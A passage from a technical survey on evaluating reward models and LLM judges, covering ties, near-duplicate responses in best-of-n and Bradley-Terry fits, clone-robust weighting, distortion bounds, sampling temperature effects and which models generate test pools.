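If the labels record the 30 ties, C is 56 and D is 14. The reward model gets 0.42 on tau-a, 0.50 on tau-b and 0.60 on gamma. The judge gets 0.42, 0.60 and 0.60 on the same measures. A reward model that never tied would reach only 0.70 on tau-a and 0.84 on tau-b even if it ordered all 70 distinct pairs correctly. A reported tau is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the variant and gives the share of ties.

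### Equally valid answers in RewardBench 2

Questions with several right answers raise a similar problem, even when the answers are very different from each other. A reward model should give equally good answers about the same score, so the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 checks how much scores vary among right answers, as well as whether right answers score higher than wrong ones.

Suppose a reward model scores red 2.0, green 1.6, violet 0.9 and the wrong answer, brown, 0.5. It passes the first check but fails the second, because violet leads brown by only 0.4 while red leads violet by 1.1. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet. Malik and colleagues included the second check so that the incentive to be correct would outweigh the incentive to give less varied correct answers.

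A reward model can do well elsewhere in the benchmark and still do badly in Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scores 96.6 in Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic, but 67.4 in Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a judge, scores 97.0 in Focus and 90.6 in Ties. Training data has a large effect on Ties scores. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. Their best models scored 62.4 and 56.0 in Ties when trained on one dataset alone, and 87.6 when trained on both.

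### Fewer effective draws in best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, a near-copy uses up a draw without adding a new option. If quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes no errors, the best of 16 independent draws has an expected quality of 1.77, compared with 1.42 for 8 draws and 1.03 for 4. If the 16 responses are four distinct ones, each appearing four times, selection does only as well as it would with 4 independent draws and loses 42 percent of the gain from 16. The effective n of a pool is the number of independent draws that would give the same expected maximum, so this pool has an effective n of 4.

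The loss also occurs on tasks with a right answer. If a policy answers correctly one time in five, 16 independent draws include a correct answer 97 percent of the time, but four independent draws, each copied four times, include one only 59 percent of the time. Training that makes a policy repeat itself, as GRPO did in *Vector Policy Optimization*, leaves best-of-n with even fewer distinct responses to choose from. Sampling temperature also affects how many distinct responses a policy produces.

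Near-copies are worth slightly more than exact copies. Suppose a developer makes 16 candidates by rewriting a single draft, quality is normally distributed, and the quality of any two rewrites has correlation ρ. The expected maximum, measured from the mean, is then √(1 − ρ) times the value for independent drafts. That is 1.25 standard deviations when ρ is 0.5, about the same as for six independent drafts, and 0.56 when ρ is 0.9, about the same as for two.

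Near-copies waste places in the pool, and when the reward model makes errors, they can also make selection worse. With a noise spread of 1, a reward model picks the better of two responses that are 1 unit apart 76 percent of the time. If the pool instead contains 15 paraphrases of the worse response, each with its own independent error, the better response wins only 26 percent of the time, because each paraphrase is another chance for a high score by luck. In practice, a reward model's errors on paraphrases are probably correlated, so the figure would lie between 26 and 76 percent. With exact copies, which all receive the same score, it would stay at 76 percent.

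Duplicates can also be informative. If many independently sampled solutions to a math problem reach the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right. Merging the duplicates would remove the count of how many solutions reached each answer. Malik and colleagues used these counts to choose reference answers for the math domain of RewardBench 2 by majority vote, then checked every item by hand.

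Malik and colleagues also had to consider ties in correctness when they tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection. They tried several strong policies as generators, but too many of the 16 responses were correct, which left the reward models little to distinguish, so the team used a weaker policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT.

### When the divergence formula is only an upper bound

Best-of-n makes high-scoring responses more common than they are under the base policy. Researchers measure the size of this shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which lets them compare best-of-n with a trained policy that has moved equally far. To compute it, take the probability of each response after selection, divide by its probability under the base policy, and average the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses. The usual formula for best-of-n is

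KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that each response has negligible probability. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. Then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density nuⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n draws. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the best of n draws, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

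If the policy repeats responses, each repeated response covers an interval of values of u. Recording only the response discards the exact u, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. The formula is therefore an upper bound for any policy that gives some responses a non-negligible probability.

The formula can overstate the divergence by a large amount. Suppose a policy has four equally likely responses, all with different scores. For n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the true divergence is 1.33. As n grows, the formula's value rises without limit, while the true divergence never exceeds log 4, or 1.39. A plot of quality against the formula's value would therefore overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the base policy and make the method look less efficient than it is.

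Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is nearly exact for complete texts. Suppose the policy has four equally likely answers, each with countless wordings, and every wording of a better answer outscores every wording of a worse one. Best-of-16 then moves 1.84 nats from the base policy, of which 1.33 come from choosing a better answer and about 0.5 from choosing among wordings of the same answer.

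### Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda count

Near-duplicates can also distort a reward model during training, because the reward that a Bradley-Terry fit assigns to a response depends on which responses raters compared it with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* for an idealized case. In this case, there is only one prompt, the model can give each response any score, and enough raters have compared every pair to reveal the population's true preferences.

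Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Training chooses scores r to minimize

−E[ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) ]

where E averages over pairs of responses drawn independently from the pool. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

E over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = E over z of P(y ≻ z)

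The right side is the average win rate of y against the pool, which voting theory calls the Borda count. The left side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. For a response with score t, this is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the pool. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang show that the order still holds when developers add the usual penalty on large scores.

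A real reward model can depart from this order because it scores all prompts and responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a linear scoring rule can rank two responses in the wrong order even when all raters agree on which is better. The Borda result therefore describes the optimum of the training objective, which a trained model may not reach.

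### How one copy changes the winner

Procaccia and colleagues construct a case in which adding a single copy of one response changes the winner. Three groups of raters compare responses a, b and c. The probability that a rater chooses one response over another is the chosen response's value in the table divided by the sum of the two responses' values. For example, the first group chooses a over b with probability 100/110, or 91 percent.

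| Response | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Averaging over the groups gives the win rates below. A response's Borda total is the sum of its win rates against the others, and the last column shows this total after adding one exact copy of c to the pool.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Borda total | Total with a copy of c |
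|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| b | 0.36 | – | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | – | 0.91 | 1.41 |

Adding the copy of c changes the winner from a to b, although no rater has changed their mind. Raters prefer b to c 64 percent of the time but prefer a to c only 45 percent, so a second c helps b more than it helps a. Collecting more comparisons would not change this, because the win rates are already exact.

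If the pool contains b, c and five copies of a, response c wins with a total of 3.11, compared with 3.09 for each copy of a. Whoever builds the pool can therefore make any of the three responses win by choosing what to copy. In this population, a has the highest average reward, at 2.53, compared with 2.30 for b and 2.07 for c, so raters are worse off on average when copying makes b or c win instead.

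Some developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. This doesn't solve the problem here. Before c is copied, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so each response wins one contest. Afterward, b wins two and the others still win one each.

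### A weighted fit that resists near-copies

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find. Halpern and colleagues argue that near-copies are common in generated text because a policy tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The number of variants of an answer in the pool then depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people prefer.

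Procaccia and colleagues define robustness to approximate clones as follows. Each response has a position in space, such as its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text. A training method is robust if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

- The two similar responses get rewards within δ of each other.
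- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the observed win rates match those of the whole population, because a near-copy could otherwise add useful data. It is stricter than the independence of clones that Nicolaus Tideman proposed for elections in 1987, which concerns only the winner. The standard Bradley-Terry fit does not meet the definition, because even an exact copy, at distance zero, changes the rewards in the example above.

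To correct for near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues give each response y a weight w(y), the share of all possible responses that lie closer to y than to any other response in the pool. In the training loss, they multiply the term for each pair (y, z) by w(y)w(z) and the penalty on each response's score by that response's weight.

For example, if the space is a square with sides of length 1, responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-copy gets 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

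In the a, b and c example, suppose each response starts with a weight of one third and the copy takes half of c's weight. If a response compared with itself counts as one half, the weighted win rates are 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c. These are the same as before the copy was added, so a still wins.

The guarantee requires every rater's reward to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the difference in reward between two responses is at most a constant K times the distance between them. Responses that are close together must therefore have almost equal rewards. This assumption can fail when a small edit changes the meaning. "The coat costs 61.20 euros" and "The coat costs 62.10 euros" probably have similar embeddings, but only one is right. The weighted fit would then treat the correct and incorrect answers as near-copies and reduce the influence of both.

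Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. Developers have to decide which responses count as close, even though they no longer have to find duplicates.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but art had the highest once the dataset included near-copies. With the weighted fit, the average rewards for the three topics hardly changed. The problem can therefore occur outside the idealized theory, in a dataset where each response appears in only one comparison. The test used only one prompt and simulated raters, so it doesn't show how often near-copies distort real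 reward models, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge.

### When duplicates cannot change the order

If all raters share a single Bradley-Terry preference, duplicates cannot change how responses rank by average win rate. The win rate of y against z is then σ(r\*(y) − r\*(z)) for one true reward r\*, so a response with a higher true reward has a higher win rate against every opponent, and therefore a higher average in any pool.

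Duplicates still reduce precision. If raters see each pair equally often, one comparison in three is between a and b in a pool of a, b and c. Adding a copy of c reduces that share to one in six, and another sixth of the comparisons are between c and its copy. With the same total number of labels, the standard error of the direct win rate between a and b rises by a factor of √2.

A reversal requires disagreement among raters, but disagreement alone is not enough. The difference between two responses' Borda counts is the average difference between their win rates against the same opponents. If one response does better against every opponent, no mix of opponents can reverse the order. But if the leading response does worse against some opponent, adding enough copies of that opponent will reverse it. In the example, a does better than b against a and b, but worse against c.

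This suggests that near-duplicates matter most for questions of taste, politics or tone, where reversals are more likely. When raters share a standard, as they often do for arithmetic or code that either runs or fails, win rates should roughly follow a common order.

### Distortion and how developers sample pairs

A change of winner matters more if the new winner is much worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible harm as distortion. This is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could give raters, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all populations of raters. A distortion of 2 means training can lose up to half the achievable utility.

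In their model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means more decisive raters. If each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, because populations with different utilities can produce identical win rates.

The guarantees for RLHF depend on how developers sample response pairs and on whether training must keep the policy close to a reference policy, usually the model before training.

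| Sampling of pairs and limit on the policy | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|
| Both responses drawn independently from one pool, with no limit on the policy | At least about β for large β, and at most on the order of β² |
| Both drawn independently, with the policy kept near a reference policy | Can grow exponentially with β |
| The two responses drawn in a correlated way | No bound for a given β |

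The exponential case relies on a heavily repeated response. Nearly all raters love response c, like a slightly and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority cares only about b. The pool contains so many copies of c that raters almost always compare a and b with c rather than with each other. Both usually lose to c, but the minority's strong support gives b a slightly higher win rate than a. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a, although a's average utility is far higher. This does no harm if the policy can write c. But if the reference policy almost never writes c, and the trained policy has to stay close to it, the remaining options are a and b, and training favors b.

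Gölz and colleagues describe this case with one copy of c that has a high probability of being sampled, and note that many copies sampled evenly would be equivalent. The result depends on a large mismatch between the pool and the reference policy. Their paper leaves open whether RLHF has a better guarantee when the pool comes from the reference policy.

The unbounded case uses a long chain of responses. Each one narrowly beats the one before it, but average utility falls toward zero along the chain. If almost all comparisons are between neighbors, the last response gets the highest fitted reward.

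Nash learning from human feedback avoids both problems. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose responses do well in pairwise comparisons against those of any other allowed policy. Its distortion stays at about β/2 however developers sample the pairs. If raters prefer their least favorite response to their favorite 1 percent of the time, β is 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34. In the a, b and c example, the method would choose a and c 42 percent of the time each and b 15 percent. An exact copy of c would share c's probability without affecting a or b. Halpern and colleagues warn, however, that even very close near-copies can change the probabilities.

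All these bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues did not measure the utility lost in any real preference dataset.

### Clones in model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to votes between pairs of them, so near-identical models can affect its rankings in the same way. Many leaderboards express the scores as Elo ratings, a system from chess. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, give the formula for the probability that player i beats player j, where θ is a player's rating:

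Pr(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

Suppose a, b and c are language models with the win rates above, and each pair gets the same number of votes. Model a would lead b by about 21 points. If the developer of c then released a second, nearly identical version, a would fall about 17 points behind b, even though neither a nor b had changed.

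Uneven sampling can have a similar effect without any clones. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena collects extra votes for new and highly ranked models, which gives those models more weight in the other models' ratings. Under their assumptions, some sampling patterns could rank a model first even though its average usefulness is far below another model's.

Other ranking methods resist clones. Lanctot and colleagues describe Nash averaging, which derives ratings from the equilibrium of a game between the models. These ratings do not change when someone adds a clone. But clone resistance is only one consideration. Lanctot and colleagues also measured how quickly different methods approached a correct ranking from limited data, using simulated results and the scores of agents that play Atari games. In their experiments, Elo was consistently reliable despite its known theoretical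 flaws. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did about as well on the simulated data and significantly better on the Atari scores.

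## Experiments that change the sampling temperature

A reward model's accuracy can differ between responses sampled at temperature 0.3 and at 1.0, because each temperature produces a different distribution of response pairs. Its accuracy on a mix of the two can differ again, because the mix also includes pairs with one response from each temperature. Suppose half of a large pool comes from each temperature. About a quarter of random pairs then have both responses from 0.3, a quarter have both from 1.0, and half have one from each. If the model orders 65 percent of the first group correctly, 70 percent of the second and 95 percent of the third, its accuracy on the mixed pool is about 81 percent, higher than at either temperature alone.

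### Three effects of temperature on a pool

Raising the temperature can change the average quality of the responses, how widely their quality varies, and what kinds of mistakes they contain.

Average quality often falls as temperature rises, though sometimes only slightly. *MATO* (2026) presents a method that adapts a language model to a user's preferences during generation. The method's average reward, as estimated by a stand-in for the user, fell from 0.331 at temperature 0 to 0.298 at temperature 1. If every response to a prompt gets worse by the same amount, the differences between responses stay the same, and so should pairwise accuracy. But average quality also affects which prompts are usable. If a policy is right 95 percent of the time, only 19 percent of prompts with four responses have both a right and a wrong one, compared with 59 percent if it is right 80 percent of the time.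 An evaluator who needs right–wrong pairs therefore tests the reward model on a different set of prompts at each temperature.

Temperature can change the spread of response quality without changing the average. *Vector Policy Optimization* sampled a policy trained with GRPO on a question-answering task at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5. The average score of a single response was 0.735 at both ends of the range, but the expected best score among 30 responses rose from 0.767 to 0.788.

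Temperature also changes the kinds of mistakes a policy makes. At a low temperature, it tends to repeat its most probable mistake. Higher temperatures produce a wider variety of mistakes and, eventually, incoherent text. A reward model may easily reject incoherent text but have trouble rejecting an unfamiliar wrong answer that is clearly written.

These effects can raise or lower accuracy. The table shows the earlier noise model applied to a pool before and after an increase in temperature. In that model, accuracy depends on the ratio of the quality spread to the noise spread.

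| Pool | Quality spread | Noise spread | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 0.5 | 1 | 64.8% |
| After, if only quality varies more | 1 | 1 | 75.0% |
| After, if both spreads double | 1 | 2 | 64.8% |
| After, if the noise triples | 1 | 3 | 60.2% |

### Two local judges at three temperatures

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a small GPT-2 model answered 100 questions once at each of three temperature settings. Nine people rated all 300 responses from 0 to 100, and two judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored them on the same scale. Each figure in the table is based on 100 responses. The mean absolute error is the average gap between a judge's score and the mean human rating.

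| Generator temperature | Correlation, LLaMA | Correlation, Qwen | Mean absolute error, LLaMA | Mean absolute error, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.165 | 0.314 | 31.97 | 22.06 |
| Medium | 0.372 | 0.436 | 26.81 | 19.13 |
| High | 0.264 | 0.184 | 24.33 | 14.74 |

Both judges had their highest correlation at the medium setting, but the differences between settings could easily be sampling error. The usual test compares correlations after applying Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), to each correlation r. With 100 responses, a transformed correlation has a standard error of 0.10, and the difference between two independent ones has a standard error of 0.14. Of the six differences between settings, three per judge, the largest is Qwen's drop from 0.436 to 0.184. It is 1.96 standard errors, right at the usual threshold for significance. The other five are all below 1.6, and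 one borderline result among six comparisons is weak evidence of a real difference.

Fisher's formula probably also understates the error. Over all 300 responses, the study's bootstrap interval for Qwen's correlation runs from 0.178 to 0.491, about one and a half times as wide as the formula predicts. Even if the formula were right, an evaluator would need about 1,300 responses per setting for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between correlations of 0.25 and 0.35.

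The fall in mean absolute error, more than 7 points for both judges from the low to the high setting, is more convincing. Scaling the study's overall confidence intervals to 100 responses puts each drop at about three standard errors. Mean absolute error includes a judge's general leniency, which doesn't affect correlation. Both judges were too generous, LLaMA by 23.0 points on average and Qwen by 9.5. So the choice of measure affects which temperature seems best for a judge.

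### Best-of-n when wrong answers scatter

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on best-of-n selection at a range of temperatures. Two policies, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, generated solutions to competition mathematics problems. For both policies, best-of-n accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose. Coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool) and majority-voting accuracy stayed stable until the temperature passed about 0.9. Up to that point, the pools contained a correct solution about as often as at lower temperatures, but the reward models selected one less often.

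The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the size of the drop is hard to judge. Best-of-n accuracy also varied between runs, ranging from 61 to 70 percent in five repeats of one experiment with Qwen2.5-3B.

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to rare wrong answers. A reward model trains on a limited set of response pairs, so unusual answers may be unlike anything in that set, and some wrong ones get high scores. A higher temperature produces more of these unusual answers. As evidence, Li and colleagues report that for most problems, the final answer of the highest-scoring wrong response appeared fewer than five times in the pool. They also took 16 samples for each of 200 problems and found that the entropy of the wrong answers, a measure of how scattered they are, rose with temperature.

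The frequency count does not show that reward models are worse at scoring rare answers. Suppose ten wrong responses share one answer, and ten others each have a different answer. If the reward model gave each distinct answer a random score, the highest-scoring wrong answer would be a rare one with probability 10/11, because 10 of the 11 distinct answers are rare.

Scattering wrong responses across many answers can harm selection even if the reward model is equally accurate on common and rare answers. Suppose a pool has one correct response and eight wrong ones. The correct response scores 2 units higher on average, and each distinct answer's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If all eight wrong responses share the same answer and score, the correct response scores highest 92 percent of the time. If they have eight different answers, it scores highest only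 69 percent of the time. Pairwise accuracy is 92 percent in both pools, so an evaluator who measured only pairwise accuracy would miss the drop.

Majority voting holds up better because scattered wrong answers split the vote. A weighted vote combines majority voting with reward scores by adding up the scores of all responses that reach the same answer. It beat best-of-n in all five repeats, by 3.4 points on average.

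Rare answers can also be correct. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) tries to forecast how much a model will gain from extra samples. Some of its largest errors occurred at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, where few samples agreed but the reward model could still pick out a rare correct answer. Li and colleagues found something similar on problems that Qwen2.5-3B had solved at most once in ten attempts. Majority voting over 128 samples got 5.3 percent of these problems right, while best-of-128 got 17.3 percent with one reward model and 21.8 percent with another. A higher temperature may therefore help best-of-n on hard problems by adding a few correct answers to the pool, but it is more likely to add wrong ones on easy problems, where most samples are already correct.

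### Pools that span several temperatures

In *Before and After Temperature*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to 500 creative prompts once at each of three temperatures: 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then ranked the three responses to each prompt by creativity, with instructions to penalize incoherence. The average rank correlation between the two judges was 0.79. Three human raters ranked the responses to 150 of the prompts, and their average correlation with each other was 0.77.

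Most of this agreement comes from the temperature 1.5 response, which was easy to rank last. GPT-4o put it last on 499 of the 500 prompts, and Gemini did so on all 500. At that temperature, 88 percent of the sampled tokens were outside the model's 200 most likely choices, so the text was largely incoherent.

If two judges agree on which of three responses is worst, their Spearman correlation is 1 when they order the other two the same way and 0.5 when they reverse them. If both judges ordered those two by coin flip, their correlation would average 0.75, and they would agree on 83 percent of all pairs. The judges' first-place counts and average correlation imply that they chose the same winner only about 56 percent of the time on prompts where neither declared a tie. The human correlation implies about 54 percent if the raters never tied the top two.

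A scorer that detects only incoherence would do even better. The study's best automatic measure is based on the number of plausible next tokens in the model's distribution before the temperature was applied. It had a rank correlation of 0.918 with the average of the two judges and 0.870 with the human majority, although measures of this type did not separate responses sampled at temperature 0.3 from those sampled at 0.8.

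Suppose a measure ranks the response sampled at temperature 1.5 last and ties the other two. Its correlation is 0.87 with any ranking that also puts that response last but doesn't tie the other two, and 1 with any ranking that has the same tie. If two judges both put that response last but disagree about which response is best, averaging their ranks produces the same tie. Disagreement between the judges can therefore raise the measure's correlation with their average, which would explain why 0.918 is higher than 0.870.

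These correlations provide little evidence about whether a reward model can distinguish two good stories. The comparison of the 0.3 and 0.8 responses is much more informative, and on it both the judges and the human raters were close to chance.

### Trained policies at the same temperature

Two policies can produce very different candidate pools at the same temperature. *Vector Policy Optimization* drew 30 candidates per question at temperature 0.7 from a base model and two trained versions of it. One version was trained with GRPO and the other with the paper's own method, VPO, which rewards sets of answers with different strengths. A candidate is distinct if its reward differs from the others', and a distinct candidate is competent if it earns at least half of the maximum score.

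| Policy | Distinct candidates per pool | Groups of three with more than one distinct candidate | Competent distinct candidates per pool | Best score among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.04 | 45.4% | 0.88 | 0.423 |
| GRPO | 1.33 | 10.8% | 1.09 | 0.728 |
| VPO | 3.33 | 85.3% | 2.44 | 0.832 |

GRPO training greatly improved the scores but left few differences for a reward model to detect. When three candidates do not all have the same reward, two or three of their three pairs differ. The figures in the table therefore imply that 7 to 11 percent of random pairs from the GRPO policy differ in reward, compared with 30 to 45 percent from the base model. Even with the temperature kept at 0.7, the candidate pool would be much narrower after training.

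Counting exact copies would not reveal this narrowing if the responses were long. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses at temperature 1, about 8,170 had different texts, but many of those could still have had the same merits and faults.

Raising the temperature did not undo the effect of training. In a separate set of runs on the same task, the best score among 30 GRPO candidates was 0.788 at temperature 1.5, below VPO's 0.847 at temperature 0.7. On a second task, which requires a chain of five deductions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased GRPO's best score from 0.251 to 0.273, and VPO's only from 0.285 to 0.287.

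A temperature of 1.5 made Llama's creative writing incoherent in one study but left the GRPO policy's average score unchanged in the other. GRPO had probably put so much probability on the policy's preferred tokens that it rarely sampled others even at the higher temperature, although the tasks also differed. An evaluator therefore can't judge how varied a pool of responses is from the sampling temperature alone.

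### Whether the order of scorers changes

Few temperature experiments compare several reward models or judges closely enough to show whether their ranking changes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports one reversal. Qwen had the higher correlation with human ratings at the low and medium settings, but LLaMA led at the high setting, by 0.264 to 0.184. Both judges scored the same responses, and their scores had an overall correlation of 0.53. Accounting for this correlation, LLaMA's lead is about 0.8 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Qwen had the lower mean absolute error at all three settings.

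Li and colleagues tested more than one reward model. In their temperature analysis, they compared best-of-n with majority voting and coverage, but did not discuss whether the ranking of the reward models changed with temperature.

The evidence is better on whether temperature changes the ranking of the models that generate the responses. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four language models on 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with the same judge scoring every response. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points for any model, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Because the experiment used only one judge, it cannot show whether temperature would change a ranking of judges.

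Averages over many questions can also hide the effect of temperature. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) argues that the choice of temperature matters most for questions that take the policy about as many attempts to solve as there are samples. Suppose a different temperature multiplies the chance that each sample is correct by 1.5. With 16 samples, coverage rises from 56 to 71 percent on a question that the policy originally solved once in 20 attempts. It rises only from 1.6 to 2.4 percent on a question solved once in 1,000 attempts, and it is already almost complete on one solved half the time. If most questions in a test are very easy or very hard for the policy, overall coverage will hardly change.

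None of these experiments shows that changing the generator's temperature reverses the ranking of two reward models. The noise model shows that a reversal is possible when the reward models are good at detecting different kinds of error. Testing for a reversal would require scoring the same prompts with several reward models at each temperature, with enough responses to measure the differences between the reward models.

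## Experiments that change which models write the candidates

Replacing the models that write the responses can change a pool's average quality, style and typical mistakes at once. Several studies have varied these models and scored their responses with ten or more reward models or judges, enough to show how much the results depend on which models wrote the responses.

### Ten reward models trained on flipped labels

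Wen and colleagues wanted to know which kind of test set best predicts how useful a reward model will be. They merged eight public preference datasets and made ten versions of the training data, each with a different share of its labels flipped at random. Versions with more flips included all the flips from versions with fewer, so a version with 15 percent of its labels flipped would differ from one with 5 percent flipped in only 10 percent of the labels. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each version to produce ten reward models.

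The study used each of the ten reward models in turn as the reference, with its scores standing in for true quality, and tested the other nine against it, for 90 combinations in all. Because the reference is itself a reward model, a tested model's accuracy in this study equals its inter-model agreement with the reference.

To measure usefulness, Wen and colleagues optimized a policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against each reward model in two ways: best-of-n with 1,280 responses per prompt, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. They then calculated the share of the achievable gain that came from optimizing against each reward model. For example, if optimizing against the reference raises the average reference score by 2 points and optimizing against a tested model raises it by 1.5, the tested model's share is 0.75. A test set is good at identifying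 useful reward models if accuracy on it correlates strongly with this share.

### Mixed pools and single-model pools

All the test sets used the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench. One kept RewardBench's own responses, which come from many models, and each of the others took all its responses from a single model. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy on each test set and the share of the gain delivered.

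| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (many models) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |

For best-of-n, the mixed pool predicted results best and the policy's own responses predicted them worst, which is surprising because best-of-n selects among those responses. For PPO, the policy's own responses predicted results best, but only by a small margin. Wen and colleagues conclude that a test set does not need responses from the policy that a developer plans to optimize.

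The differences between pools are uncertain. Wen and colleagues drew each single-model test set 64 times, and the correlations typically varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between draws. That figure leaves out the variation from training the policies, which may be large for PPO. An appendix reports a correlation of 0.484 for the same ten reward models and the same PPO setting, with no penalty for moving away from the original policy, while the main result was 0.610. They do not explain this difference, which is as large as the whole range across the four single-model pools. The 90 combinations also share just ten reward models, so they carry much less information than 90 independent tests would.

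The choice of prompts sometimes mattered more than which model wrote the candidates. Best-of-n results on math prompts correlated at 0.610 with accuracy on math prompts, and at between 0.244 and 0.343 with accuracy on the other four categories. For chat, however, accuracy on chat prompts predicted best-of-n results less well than accuracy on any other category did.

### Quality rank and the number of responses

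Wen and colleagues suspected that the quality of the paired responses mattered more than which model wrote them. They collected many responses to each prompt, ranked them by the reference model's score, and built test sets from particular ranks. Accuracy was most predictive of best-of-n results when the chosen response came from the middle ranks and the rejected one from the lower ranks. For PPO, the most predictive test sets paired a high-ranked response with a middle-ranked one.

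They suggest that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so its responses end up near the top of the ranking, and a reward model has to order good responses correctly. This is plausible for PPO, but it is less clear why middling responses should be the most informative for best-of-n, since the best of 1,280 responses should also rank near the top.

The correlations in the table may differ between models simply because the models write responses of different quality. Vicuna-7B is the oldest of the four models and probably the weakest, so its pool should contain more low-quality and middling responses. Among the single-model pools, it gave the highest correlation for best-of-n and the lowest for PPO. Llama-3-8B, a stronger model, gave the lowest for best-of-n and the highest for PPO.

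Testing five responses per prompt instead of two also slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and results, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the variation between draws of the two-response test sets. With five responses, that variation fell by more than half, from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-n and from 0.047 to 0.018 for PPO. The higher correlations may only reflect more precise measurement of accuracy, because five responses give ten pairs per prompt, and reducing the random error in a measurement raises its correlation with anything it predicts.

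More responses also require more labeling. When Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of responses, adding responses per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When they simulated a fixed number of noisy pairwise comparisons, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, but the gains diminished quickly when there were few comparisons. Extra responses made no significant difference for PPO.

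### Why flipped labels cannot test for reversals

The experiment compares how well different pools predict usefulness. It provides little evidence about whether a new pool can reverse the order of two reward models, because the ten models differ only in label noise.

Suppose a share P of raters prefers response y to response z, and a developer flips a share α of the labels at random. The share of labels that favor y becomes

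(1 − α)P + α(1 − P) = α + (1 − 2α)P

If P is 0.8, flipping 15 percent of the labels lowers the share to 0.71, and 30 percent lowers it to 0.62. As long as α is below one half, a higher P always gives a higher share after flipping. The same holds for a response's average win rate, which determines its rank in an idealized Bradley-Terry fit. With unlimited data, all ten reward models would therefore rank the responses in the same order. With limited data, flipping weakens the signal and makes the fitted scores noisier.

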